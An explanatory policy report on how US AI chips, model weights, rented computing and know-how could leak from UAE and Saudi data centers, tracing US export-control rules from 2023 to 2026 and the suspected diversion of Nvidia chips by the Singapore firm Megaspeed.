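# How US AI technology could leak from data centers in the Gulf: chips, model weights, rented computing, know-how and local capability

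## What a Gulf AI data center holds, and the five ways it could leak

An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses thousands of specialized chips along with the power supply, cooling and network links they need. US technology companies and state-backed firms in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are building several very large ones in the Gulf. The US government treats the chips as strategic goods. It has restricted their sale to China since 2022 and later extended license requirements to the Gulf. Since the largest projects became public in May 2025, American legislators, officials and researchers have argued over whether they spread American influence or give American technology away. Several things could leak, by different routes and to different recipients, and not all of them would end up in China, although the worry is usually shortened to "technology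 leaks to China".

### Chips, weights and where a model runs

AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of multiplications at once. Most large AI data centers use chips from the US company Nvidia, such as the H100, which dates from 2022, and the B200 and GB300 from the newer Blackwell generation. Compute is the computing power these chips supply, measured in chips, operations or hours of use. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security, explains that governments care so much about compute because it is physical and comes from a narrow supply chain, so states can control it far more easily than ideas.

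A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which Harithas (2025) describes as the "final mathematical parameters that encode an AI system's learned capabilities". To find those numbers, a process called training, the developer starts with random weights, feeds the model text, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the weights to reduce that error, and repeats this for weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips. Running the finished model, called inference, does not change the weights. The chips turn a user's question into numbers, combine these with the weights and produce an answer piece by piece. Running one copy of a model takes only a small fraction of the chips used to train it, although a popular service runs many copies.

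Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models closed and sell access over the network, so customers send in text and get text back. A customer in Abu Dhabi can use a closed model running in Texas without the weights leaving Texas. But chips need the weights in memory to compute an answer, so a company that wants to run the model in Abu Dhabi must put a copy of the weights there.

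Companies have reason to run models close to their users because inference is sensitive to delay, while training can happen almost anywhere, as Brookings explains in *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). In *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the U.S. Department of Commerce promoted the planned Abu Dhabi campus by saying that nearly half of humanity lives within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE. Larry Ellison, chairman of the cloud company Oracle, expects the first part of the campus to have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). If the campus runs closed models itself, their weights will be on its servers. Brookings also lists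 chips, proprietary software and training data among the valuables at such sites.

### The agreements of May 2025

President Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the plan for the campus on May 15, 2025, during Trump's tour of the Gulf. The plan called for 5 gigawatts of capacity, more than any other AI campus outside the United States. (Builders measure a data center by the electrical power it can draw, and a gigawatt is about the output of one full-scale nuclear reactor.) At full capacity, the campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The builder is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who is the UAE's national security adviser and Sheikh Mohamed's brother.

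Under the terms the Commerce Department announced, US companies help operate the 10-square-mile site. Only US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and approved cloud providers may use its compute. The UAE promised to prevent diversion, the physical movement of controlled chips to an unauthorized buyer or country. The Straits Times reports that the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers.

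The chip numbers come from press reports. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* gives the reported allowance as the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, with one fifth (100,000) for G42 and the rest for US companies that operate data centers in the UAE. Egan adds that the arrangement reportedly ran through 2027, with a possible extension to 2030. The finished UAE campus could hold up to 2.5 million B200s. The largest AI cluster in the world at the time, Elon Musk's Colossus in Tennessee, had 200,000 high-end chips.

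Just Security could not establish how the US companies would divide their share, who would have remote access to the machines, or what part G42 would play in managing chips it did not own. G42 might own the whole cluster and rent the US companies their portion. Some of this is now known for the first gigawatt, which is called Stargate UAE and priced at $30 billion. G42 pays for the buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle operate the data center, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate*.

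The Saudi plan is smaller and consists of separate company deals, with no central campus. The main company involved is Humain, an AI firm that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up just before Trump arrived. Egan counts agreements with Nvidia and its rival AMD for 500 megawatts of capacity each. Axios reported in *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* that the first Nvidia order was for 18,000 chips. Humain's stated goal is much larger, about 6 gigawatts by 2034, according to Atalan in *The Gulf’s AI Strategy Needs Resiliency*.

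### What stands at the end of 2026

Very little of this is running yet. In December 2026 Khazna, G42's data center subsidiary, announced that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus. The buildings are only now entering commissioning, when engineers test a facility before it takes on work, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Khazna is also about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt AI data center in Ajman, a smaller emirate (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*).

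The delay so far is modest. The head of the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala had promised the first 200 megawatts for the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). G42 said in October 2025 that the full gigawatt would take three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). The remaining 4 gigawatts are much less certain. Iranian strikes on Gulf data centers in 2026, which threaten capacity but don't leak technology, have made Emirati officials reconsider building everything on one site. Sources told Reuters that the later phases will probably be spread across several locations in the country. G42 said in the same Straits Times report that work was progressing as planned.

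Chips have arrived slowly too. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*). According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), that is enough to fill a 100-megawatt data center in each country. It also reports that only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42 by July 2026, when Washington largely lifted the license requirement for the UAE. At the same ratio of chips to power, the two new buildings have room for about 70,000 chips. The UAE also has advanced chips outside the campus. Egan writes that in December 2024 the US government approved exports to a Microsoft-run facility in the country.

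In Saudi Arabia, Humain received some Blackwell chips in December 2025, and a system with AMD chips is now live and serving customers, according to Telecompaper's *AMD, Cisco and Humain say Saudi AI infrastructure goes live*. Humain next plans to deploy about 27,000 Nvidia chips and 84 megawatts of capacity, with the first part due in the last quarter of 2026. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of those megawatts are for a US customer that Humain has not named. In October, Humain was still looking for a builder for a 100-megawatt site in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). Claims about leaks from the new Gulf sites are therefore mostly forecasts, and evidence has to come from facilities that have been running longer, many of them in other countries.

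### Why build there, and what critics fear

Supporters of the deals usually begin with electricity. Egan cites an estimate that training one leading model could take 5 gigawatts by 2030, while connecting a new data center in Virginia to the grid takes four to seven years. The Gulf states have energy, sovereign wealth funds looking for investments, and rulers who can override permitting disputes. It is less clear how much time this saves. In an economic model described at Just Security, a 100-megawatt data center in the UAE took about 22 months to connect before the Iran war, compared with two years in the United States. Under fairly cautious assumptions about wartime delays, shipping and insurance, the returns in the same model are lower in the UAE than in the United States. Cheap capital and energy seem to be stronger arguments for the deals than speed.

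The rest of the supporters' case is political. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that the agreements can commit the Gulf states to American technology and give Washington leverage over their ties to China, since only the United States can supply advanced chips at scale. The Trump administration argues that if America does not sell, China will. That was hard to believe in 2025, because the first announced deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved only 3,000 of them, according to Just Security. American leverage has had some effect, though perhaps less than it seems. G42 gave up its holdings in Chinese companies such as ByteDance before Microsoft invested in it, but Lawfare notes that they went to another investment vehicle under Sheikh Tahnoon's control.

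Critics of the Gulf AI agreements tend to name China without specifying which technology it would get. The Cipher Brief reported in May 2025 that a group of Senate Democrats had called the agreements a "breathtaking rollback of export control restrictions" and asked for guardrails to keep sensitive technology from China and Russia. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, warned that "the CCP is actively seeking indirect access to our top tech". Neither statement distinguishes between chips, models and rented computing time. Even specialists can group several routes together. Before the deals, the semiconductor researcher Konstantin Pilz told Transformer, a publication on AI policy, that even if the chips stayed in the Gulf, its governments could give China cloud access "or even just train AI models and send them to China".

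In the same Cipher Brief article, Egan treats smuggled chips and cloud access as separate problems and worries more about cloud access. Georgia Adamson, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is also concerned about the Gulf states themselves, "without the China component", because they are not democracies, have a record of surveillance, and may one day compete with the United States.

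### The five channels

Value could leave US control through a Gulf data center in five ways, or channels. They differ in what the United States loses and in whether anyone could get it back.

| Channel | What leaves | Who receives it | Lost or copied | Can anyone undo it? | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Hardware | A buyer in China, usually through middlemen | Lost to the Gulf site | Rarely, but chips age | Yes, if someone counts them |
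| Closed model weights | A file | An intelligence service, a rival developer or a criminal | Copied | No | Perhaps never |
| Rented computing | Hours of use | A Chinese developer, openly or behind a shell company | Used up; the chips stay | Future hours yes, past hours no | The operator sees the work, but not always the real customer |
| Know-how | Skills and methods | Partner engineers and their later employers | Copied | No | Seldom; it looks like normal work |
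| Local capability | Nothing has to cross a border again | The Gulf states and their companies | Built up on site | Partly, by withholding new supplies | Yes; it is public policy |

Chips can be diverted on the way, when a middleman reroutes crates that never reach the Gulf, or later, when somebody takes servers out of a data center. Brookings points out that an H100 is portable enough to smuggle, while some other designs, such as Cerebras's very large WSE-3, are much harder to steal. The receiver gains in proportion to the number of chips, so a handful is of little use for training a leading model, but tens of thousands are a serious loss. Theft from a rack leaves a gap, whereas the only trace of crates that never arrive is a mismatch between the seller's records and the contents of the building. Speaking about lawful exports, Adamson told The Cipher Brief that once the chips are abroad,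 "you really are not getting them back anytime soon". The damage does fade, because hardware wears out and newer generations overtake it.

Model weights can be exfiltrated, meaning copied out of the data center while the original stays in place. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive, though the makers of closed models do not publish their true sizes. Because the service keeps running normally, the owner may discover the theft late or not at all. The thief still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than it took to train, and avoids the cost of developing it. According to *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), attackers who get a model out can replicate it more easily and cheaply. Before the new sites existed, Yusuf Mahmood, a researcher at RAND, told Transformer that he expected it to be "significantly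 harder to adequately secure model weights" abroad.

A developer can also imitate a closed model more cheaply through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers and training a new model on them. This requires only the access that any customer has, from anywhere in the world, so it depends little on whether a copy of the weights is stored in Abu Dhabi or Texas.

With remote access, the chips stay in the data center, and a developer in China rents them from abroad over a network. "You don't actually need to own the chips," Egan told The Cipher Brief. The customer of record may be a shell company acting for someone else. This is the only channel the operator can shut off, but cutting the connection prevents only future use, and the renter keeps the files of any model it has already trained. Pilz's case of a Gulf company that trains models for a Chinese client also belongs here,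 because the client pays for the use of chips it does not possess.

Know-how is what engineers know about training models well: how to prepare the data, which settings to choose, how to run a very large cluster and what to do when it fails halfway through. It spreads through conversation and when people change jobs. Egan cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model came out little more than four months after OpenAI's o1 and roughly matched its performance. Many people believe that OpenAI's know-how helped, whether through distillation or through talk at Silicon Valley parties. That belief is weak evidence about what happened at DeepSeek, but the fact that outsiders can't settle the question suggests that such transfers are hard to detect. In the Gulf, local engineers who build and run clusters alongside American engineers would be the first to learn, and many of them might later move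 on. Only around 15 percent of the UAE's AI talent was educated in the country, according to one workforce estimate that Just Security cites, and migrant workers can take their knowledge elsewhere.

Local capability is the hardest of the five to call a leak. If G42 uses its own chips to build strong models for the Emirati state, every step may be legal, and supporters of the deals would see success in a capable partner that depends on American suppliers. Others worry about what that partner could do later. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to RAND, asked Axios "how much control do you have" over chips "sitting thousands of miles away in the desert." The United States can refuse to sell the next generation of chips, and a cluster without replacements falls behind within a few years. Until then, whoever controls the building can keep using the installed chips. Just Security raised the possibility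 that a Gulf government might also try to seize chips owned by American companies if AI became important enough to it.

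## US export conditions for the UAE, from case-by-case licenses to license-free chips

Most of the safeguards that the US government placed on Gulf data centers after 2023 were conditions on export licenses. An export license permits a particular seller to ship particular goods to a particular buyer. Because the buyer wants the goods, the government can ask for guards, inventories, inspections or a list of customers in return for the license. It loses that opportunity when the seller doesn't need a license. Since July 2026, sellers have not needed one to ship chips to the UAE's most important chip buyers.

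### The license requirement of 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, for China. A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it changed the technical limits and extended the controls to more countries. It used existing country groups in the export regulations: D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (arms-embargoed countries such as China). The UAE and Saudi Arabia were both in D:4, so from late 2023 Nvidia needed a license to sell its best chips to either country.

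BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The strictest category starts at a TPP of 4,800. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times that threshold. A second test covers smaller chips with high performance per square millimeter, since a buyer could otherwise get the same total computing power by buying more of them.

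Another control depends on who the buyer is. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) dates it to November 17, 2023. Companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent need a license for these chips even when they operate in other countries. This control still applies in the UAE, so a Chinese firm cannot legally get around the chip controls by opening a subsidiary in Dubai.

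### The data center authorization of 2024

Licensing each order separately is slow for a data center that takes deliveries for years. In October 2024 BIS offered another route in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024). The data center applies once, and BIS vets it with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. If they approve, suppliers can ship to it without a separate license for each order.

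In its application, the data center has to list its current and potential customers, disclose any business with companies on US sanctions and export blacklists, and describe its guards, its network security and its rules on which employees may reach the machines. It also has to explain how much compute each use requires. The host government has to assure the US government that the technology will be safe. If BIS approves the application, it sets out the conditions in a letter. BIS's examples of conditions include keeping out people who work for countries of concern, capping the computing power that those countries' companies can buy, and letting US officials inspect the site.

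Every six months, the data center must send BIS an inventory of its chips, an account of how it uses them, and a list of its current customers and what each one does. It may move chips only to another of its own approved sites.

These conditions cover three of the five channels fairly well. Inspectors can find missing chips by comparing the inventory with the racks. The customer list may help BIS notice a Chinese developer, though one using a well-disguised shell company might still go unnoticed. Network security and staff vetting protect model weights. The conditions do much less about know-how that engineers pick up legitimately or what the host country builds for itself. BIS expected only about ten applications.

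### The Diffusion Rule: caps on chips

The Biden administration went much further in its last week. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the license requirement for the strongest chips to the whole world, with exceptions. Companies from 18 close allies could buy almost freely if they certified that they would follow certain rules. China and the other D:5 countries remained shut out. For all other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, BIS limited the quantity of chips.

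BIS wrote the limits in TPP. Dividing by the H100's TPP turns them into chips:

| Route for a buyer in the UAE or Saudi Arabia | Limit in TPP | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a license, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses, for the whole country through 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Approved local data center company, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
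| The same company, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The national limit of 50,000 chips could double if the country's government gave Washington security assurances. Chips owned by approved companies did not count toward the limit, and a country could have several such companies. G42 could therefore have built a very large cluster if it had passed the vetting.

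BIS said it estimated how large a cluster the best models would need in each quarter, then set the company limits about 12 months, or one chip generation, behind that. The limits were meant to let companies in the Gulf do serious AI work while keeping them about a year behind the largest training runs. They were the only safeguards in these rules aimed directly at local capability. They would also have limited the damage from the other channels, because a site with fewer chips has fewer to lose or rent out.

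American cloud companies faced percentage limits instead. A US company with the broadest form of approval could place no more than 7 percent of its total AI computing power in any one country outside the allied group, and no more than 25 percent in all such countries together. At least half had to stay in the United States. A company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could thus have put 70,000 in the UAE, and more as it grew. The May 2025 agreement allowed far more, reportedly reserving about 400,000 chips a year for US companies in the UAE. To place that many within the 7 percent limit, the companies would have needed at least 5.7 million comparable chips worldwide.

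The Diffusion Rule tightened the existing vetting of data centers. Applicants had to disclose dealings with government and military bodies in China. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed approval. This could have mattered at Stargate UAE, where G42 is the builder but not the operator. BIS also told cloud providers to ask questions when a customer from outside the allied group wanted to train one of the largest models. It also introduced the first control on exporting the weights of closed models.

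None of this took effect in practice. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but on May 13, just before President Trump's Gulf tour, the administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS told its officials not to enforce it. The older license requirement for the UAE and Saudi Arabia remained, so when the presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus, every Nvidia chip for it still needed a license.

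### The November 2025 licenses

Six months later, the Commerce Department approved the first large sales, of up to 35,000 GB300s each to G42 and Humain. Just Security reports that the department acted only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges. The State Department hinted at lasting concerns about sending sensitive technology to the UAE, perhaps because of G42's reported ties to the Chinese company Huawei. Members of Congress repeated warnings from US intelligence about the UAE's relationship with China.

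The approvals came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Little else about them is public, since US export law generally keeps license files confidential. Just Security's account of what ended in 2026 suggests that one condition limited remote access from China. BIS's examples from 2024 suggest other conditions it might have set, but outsiders can't tell whether G42 and Humain had to submit inventories, name their customers or admit inspectors. They therefore can't easily judge how much protection the licenses gave, or how much the United States lost when it stopped requiring them for G42.

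The quantities were far below what the companies wanted. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year and Humain had announced 600,000 over three years. But the quantities were fairly large by the standards of the Diffusion Rule. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, a GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, nearly four times that of an H100, although much of this comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which is more useful for running models than for training them. By this measure, 35,000 GB300s equal about 133,000 H100s. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed an approved company the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 and 170,000 by the second quarter of 2026. If G42 had received 100,000 GB300s a year, one year's delivery would have exceeded the limit for 2027.

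### The rule of July 2026

BIS published the rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) in the Federal Register on July 14, 2026, four days after it took effect. The rule removed the UAE from D:4 and from D:3, the group for chemical and biological concerns, and placed it in A:5, the group for close allies.

Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) argues that the license requirement remains for most goods and that the UAE only gains access to more license exceptions, which are standing permissions with their own conditions. It disputes reports in some newspapers that the UAE could now buy chips, satellites and military goods without a license.

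For AI chips, BIS did something more complicated. A country that leaves D:4 would normally escape the chip license altogether. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE anyway and then exempted three sets of buyers:

- **Emirati government agencies**, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces. State-owned corporations and government contractors do not qualify.
- **G42 and Core42**, its cloud subsidiary, until April 6, 2027.
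- **Eight US companies** and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

The exemption covers a shipment only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list, so G42 cannot transfer its chips to an unlisted Emirati company without a license.

The legal basis for this was odd. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) points out that, for the strongest chips, BIS relied on the worldwide license requirement in the Diffusion Rule, which it had not yet rescinded but was not enforcing worldwide. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). That document describes its new controls as additions to "the current license requirements for advanced semiconductors", which suggests that unlisted Emirati buyers still need a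 license.

According to BIS, G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027 or apply again to keep their status. BIS did not define a US company for this purpose. Just Security cites reports that Emirati officials promised that American investors would own most of G42. If G42 misses the deadline, it can still ask for a new approval, like any other company in the UAE. The Secretary of Commerce decides such requests within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which helped vet data centers under the 2024 authorization, have no named role in these decisions.

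MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi investment firm, still needs licenses, but BIS "intends to favorably review" applications that involve it and would send semiconductors and servers to the UAE. The rule covers MGX in one sentence and does not explain why it should get this treatment.

### The government's reasons, and what the UAE promised

BIS gave mostly diplomatic and military reasons for the change. The United States had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and the UAE had played "a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. BIS also cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Freifeld (2026) adds in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the change creates revenue opportunities for American technology companies.

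BIS gives less space to the security argument. It called the UAE a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods, and noted that its own export control officer in the country works with local authorities against smuggling networks. It admitted that such networks might try to exploit the UAE's new status and excellent transport links. An officer can follow up suspicious shipments, which helps against chip diversion, but checking who rents a server or copies a file is a different task.

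In return, the UAE seems to have promised little that was new. BIS cited only the country's "commitment to implementing effective export controls" and the May 2025 agreement, in which the UAE had already promised to prevent diversion. Just Security likewise found no new security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia. The only new obligation with a date attached is for G42 and Core42 to become American.

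The move to A:5 may also let Emirati investors notify Washington less often when they buy into US technology firms. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) notes that the move reduces some mandatory filings with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks.

### Which conditions lapsed and which remain

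The security conditions lapsed without BIS repealing them one by one, because they depended on licenses. Under the 2024 authorization, a data center "no longer" has to meet the conditions on its chips once those chips can be sent to the same place without a license. Ordinary licenses work in much the same way. According to Just Security, G42 can now buy chips and host leading models without the security conditions on its earlier shipments, and the limits on remote access from China have also ended.

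| | Approved data center under the 2024 authorization | G42's license of November 2025 | G42's exemption since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on chips | None fixed; the Diffusion Rule would have added caps | 35,000 GB300s | None |
| Reports to BIS | Twice a year, with inventory and customers | Required, contents not public | No special reports; ordinary export records |
| US inspections | Part of the approval | Not public | Not a condition |
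| Chinese customers | BIS could ban them or cap their use | Limited, according to Just Security | General end-use rules; since November 2026, also a rule on large-scale rentals |
| End date | None fixed, but BIS could revoke it | Not public | April 6, 2027, unless BIS extends it |

The chips remain under US jurisdiction after they arrive, so G42 would still need a license to send them on to China or give them to a Chinese-owned company in the UAE. BIS stressed that a place on the approved list does not override its rules on forbidden uses and users. Covington explains that, under a May 2025 policy applying these rules to AI training, a seller may need a license if it knows, or has reason to know, that the chips will train a model for a Chinese company and that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The policy did not cover ordinary commercial models,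 which explains much of the concern about remote access. The November 2026 rule now requires a license when a foreign data center supplies large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, even for ordinary commercial models, though it exempts the recommendation systems of online retailers and social media companies.

The remaining duties prohibit certain acts but, unlike the conditions that lapsed, do not require anyone to show regularly that those acts have not happened. Under the 2024 authorization, BIS would have received a customer list every January and July and could have checked it for unfamiliar names. The July rule requires no regular report on who uses the chips, so under the exemption BIS has to learn of a problem from a supplier, an informant, an intelligence agency or its own officer. American companies on the campus may keep good records for their own reasons, and the May 2025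 agreement may contain reporting duties that neither government has published.

### Saudi Arabia still needs licenses

Saudi Arabia stayed in D:4 and has no list of exempt buyers. Humain needs a license for Nvidia's and AMD's top chips, and American cloud companies need one to install their own chips in the kingdom. Commerce can therefore keep whatever reporting and security terms it attached to Humain's 35,000 chips, and it can add more with each new license.

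The risk of a leak alone does not easily explain this difference. BIS justified the UAE's promotion by citing its military partnership and trade controls, and did not compare its data centers with Saudi ones. Just Security questions whether the special treatment can last, and predicts that Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states will ask for the same terms. If they get them, Washington will have fewer opportunities to attach conditions to sales. For now, the UAE and Saudi Arabia offer a rough natural experiment, with similar buyers under two kinds of control. Outsiders may learn little from it, because neither Humain's license terms nor G42's internal records are public.

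### The dispute over the July rule

Just Security describes the new rule as giving the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to the most advanced American AI technology. It argues that China may find it easier to use American chips through data centers in the UAE, and that the US government will have less visibility and legal authority there, which may make it harder to protect model weights from theft. It also argues that Washington has given up control over compute, one of its most valuable bargaining tools, for very little.

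The bargaining argument seems the strongest. Before July, officials could slow a shipment to G42 until they got what they wanted, as they reportedly did over investment pledges in 2025. Now they would have to publicly withdraw an approval from a military partner. But "near-unfettered" is somewhat too strong, because G42 may not resell the chips freely, the bans on certain uses remain, and its exemption lasts less than nine months unless it changes its ownership or BIS approves it again. The deadline gives officials back some leverage, at least until April 2027.

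Other critics ask who benefits personally. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company with ties to the Trump family, for its $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, attacked the decision and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its possible security risks. Just Security adds that the November 2025 approvals came after Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture of the Trump family and the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. The timing does not prove that either deal influenced policy, but it may make a future Congress or president want to reopen the rule, a risk that companies planning data centers for the 2030s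 have to consider.

Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, rejects the security criticism of the UAE's new export status. He says the status will strengthen AI security and that some of the commentary on it is inaccurate, Combs reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026). His company has an obvious interest in the outcome. The best support for his view is probably the plan to make G42 American, which even Just Security accepts would give the US government greater oversight. American regulators and courts can reach a US company more easily than a foreign one, and its executives have more to lose if they break export law. But BIS would still have to require reports on which chips are in Abu Dhabi and who rents them, because a change of owners would not by itself provide that information.

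## Megaspeed: chips suspected of being moved on to China

Of the five channels, physical diversion has left the most public evidence, including customs records, police searches and criminal charges. The best-documented suspected case involving a data center company is Megaspeed International, a Singapore firm that rents out AI computing from sites in Southeast Asia. It bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and more than a third of them are unaccounted for in the fullest public count. No court has found that Megaspeed sent any chips to China, and the company denies wrongdoing.

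### From game company to major chip buyer

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer, according to ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). In March 2023 it changed its name, and all its shares passed to a British Virgin Islands company called Huang Le Limited. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, the businesswoman who then ran Megaspeed. By November 2023 the shares had moved again, to Swiftdata, a company owned by the Singaporean businessman Tan Yong Pong. Swiftdata had existed only since October, according to The Business Times' *Jensen Huang’s alleged links to Chinese spy* (2026).

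Who controlled Megaspeed after that is disputed. Huang was no longer a listed director by November 2023, but Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. Singapore's government described her as the company's chief executive, chairperson and one of its key controllers at the time of the government's investigation. The short seller Culper Research quoted an employee in May 2026 as saying she was "actually still our boss". Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so Culper had a motive to make the story look bad for Nvidia.

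Megaspeed's total assets rose about 90-fold during 2024, to almost $3 billion. At the end of 2023 it held only $5.7 million in cash, according to Thairath Online. Its known imports cost about 800 times that amount, and Thairath Online reports that the company has not explained how it paid for the chips.

Several investigators suspect that Chinese money financed Megaspeed. *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that customers in China wanted Nvidia chips and decided that an offshore shell company would help them get around US controls. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit networks through public records, found a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Nvidia has said that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders and operates entirely outside China. Proof of Chinese financing would not show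 where the chips went, because a Chinese customer could have paid in advance for computing it planned to rent in Malaysia.

### 136,000 chips imported, 86,000 counted

Bloomberg calculated from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips, between 2023 and November 2025. Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, reportedly received more than 200 shipments in a single year (Chuah 2026, *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*). The New York Times examined nearly $2 billion of the purchases and found that most of the chips came from the US branch of a Chinese company under American sanctions (*Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, copy published by World Trade Scanner). The Republican senator Tom Cotton (2025) named the parent company as Inspur in a letter asking the Commerce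 Department to investigate.

Nvidia visited Megaspeed's sites and cataloged servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips, which leaves a gap of 50,000. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, values the missing hardware at about $1.7 billion. Most of it seems to be Blackwell chips, so Epoch AI counts it as 111,000 H100-equivalents.

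The gap is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove smuggling. Some chips may have been in warehouses or in transit, or may have arrived after Nvidia's visits. Servers that entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia could appear in both countries' customs records. Epoch AI gives investigative reporting less weight than an indictment, so its model uses a range of zero to 50,000 for the number of Megaspeed chips that reached China.

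Inspections have added to the suspicion but have not established whether chips were moved on to China. Cotton's letter, which summarizes the Times investigation, mentions near-empty offices and a Malaysian data center where US officials found controlled chips still in their boxes. Those chips could have been awaiting installation or re-export. Malaysia's trade ministry also visited sites that Speedmatrix used. *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026) reports that the ministry said in November 2026 that these visits were routine and did not clear the company. Malaysia does not require a permit to import AI chips, and it began requiring one to re-export them only in July 2025, after most of the reported Speedmatrix shipments.

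Indonesian police searched Megaspeed's local arm earlier in 2026 at the FBI's request. They found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, but no AI chips, according to *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026). An unnamed Indonesian official alleged that most of Megaspeed's hardware had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believe much of it continued to China, "possibly by private jet". A private jet carries a few tonnes at most, however, and Nvidia's own eight-chip Blackwell server weighs about 140 kilograms, so 50,000 chips in these servers would weigh almost 900 tonnes. If anyone moved that many chips, most of them probably went as ordinary freight.

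### Blackwell chips in Shanghai

In November 2026 Bloomberg found documents that place Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data center tied to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. The Business Times (2026) reports in *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* that Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a GB300 NVL72 as collateral for a $14 million loan and given the machine's serial number. The GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips that stands about two meters tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. A second company described a smaller Blackwell server at the same site when it borrowed money in late 2025. Exporting either machine to China without a US license has always been illegal.

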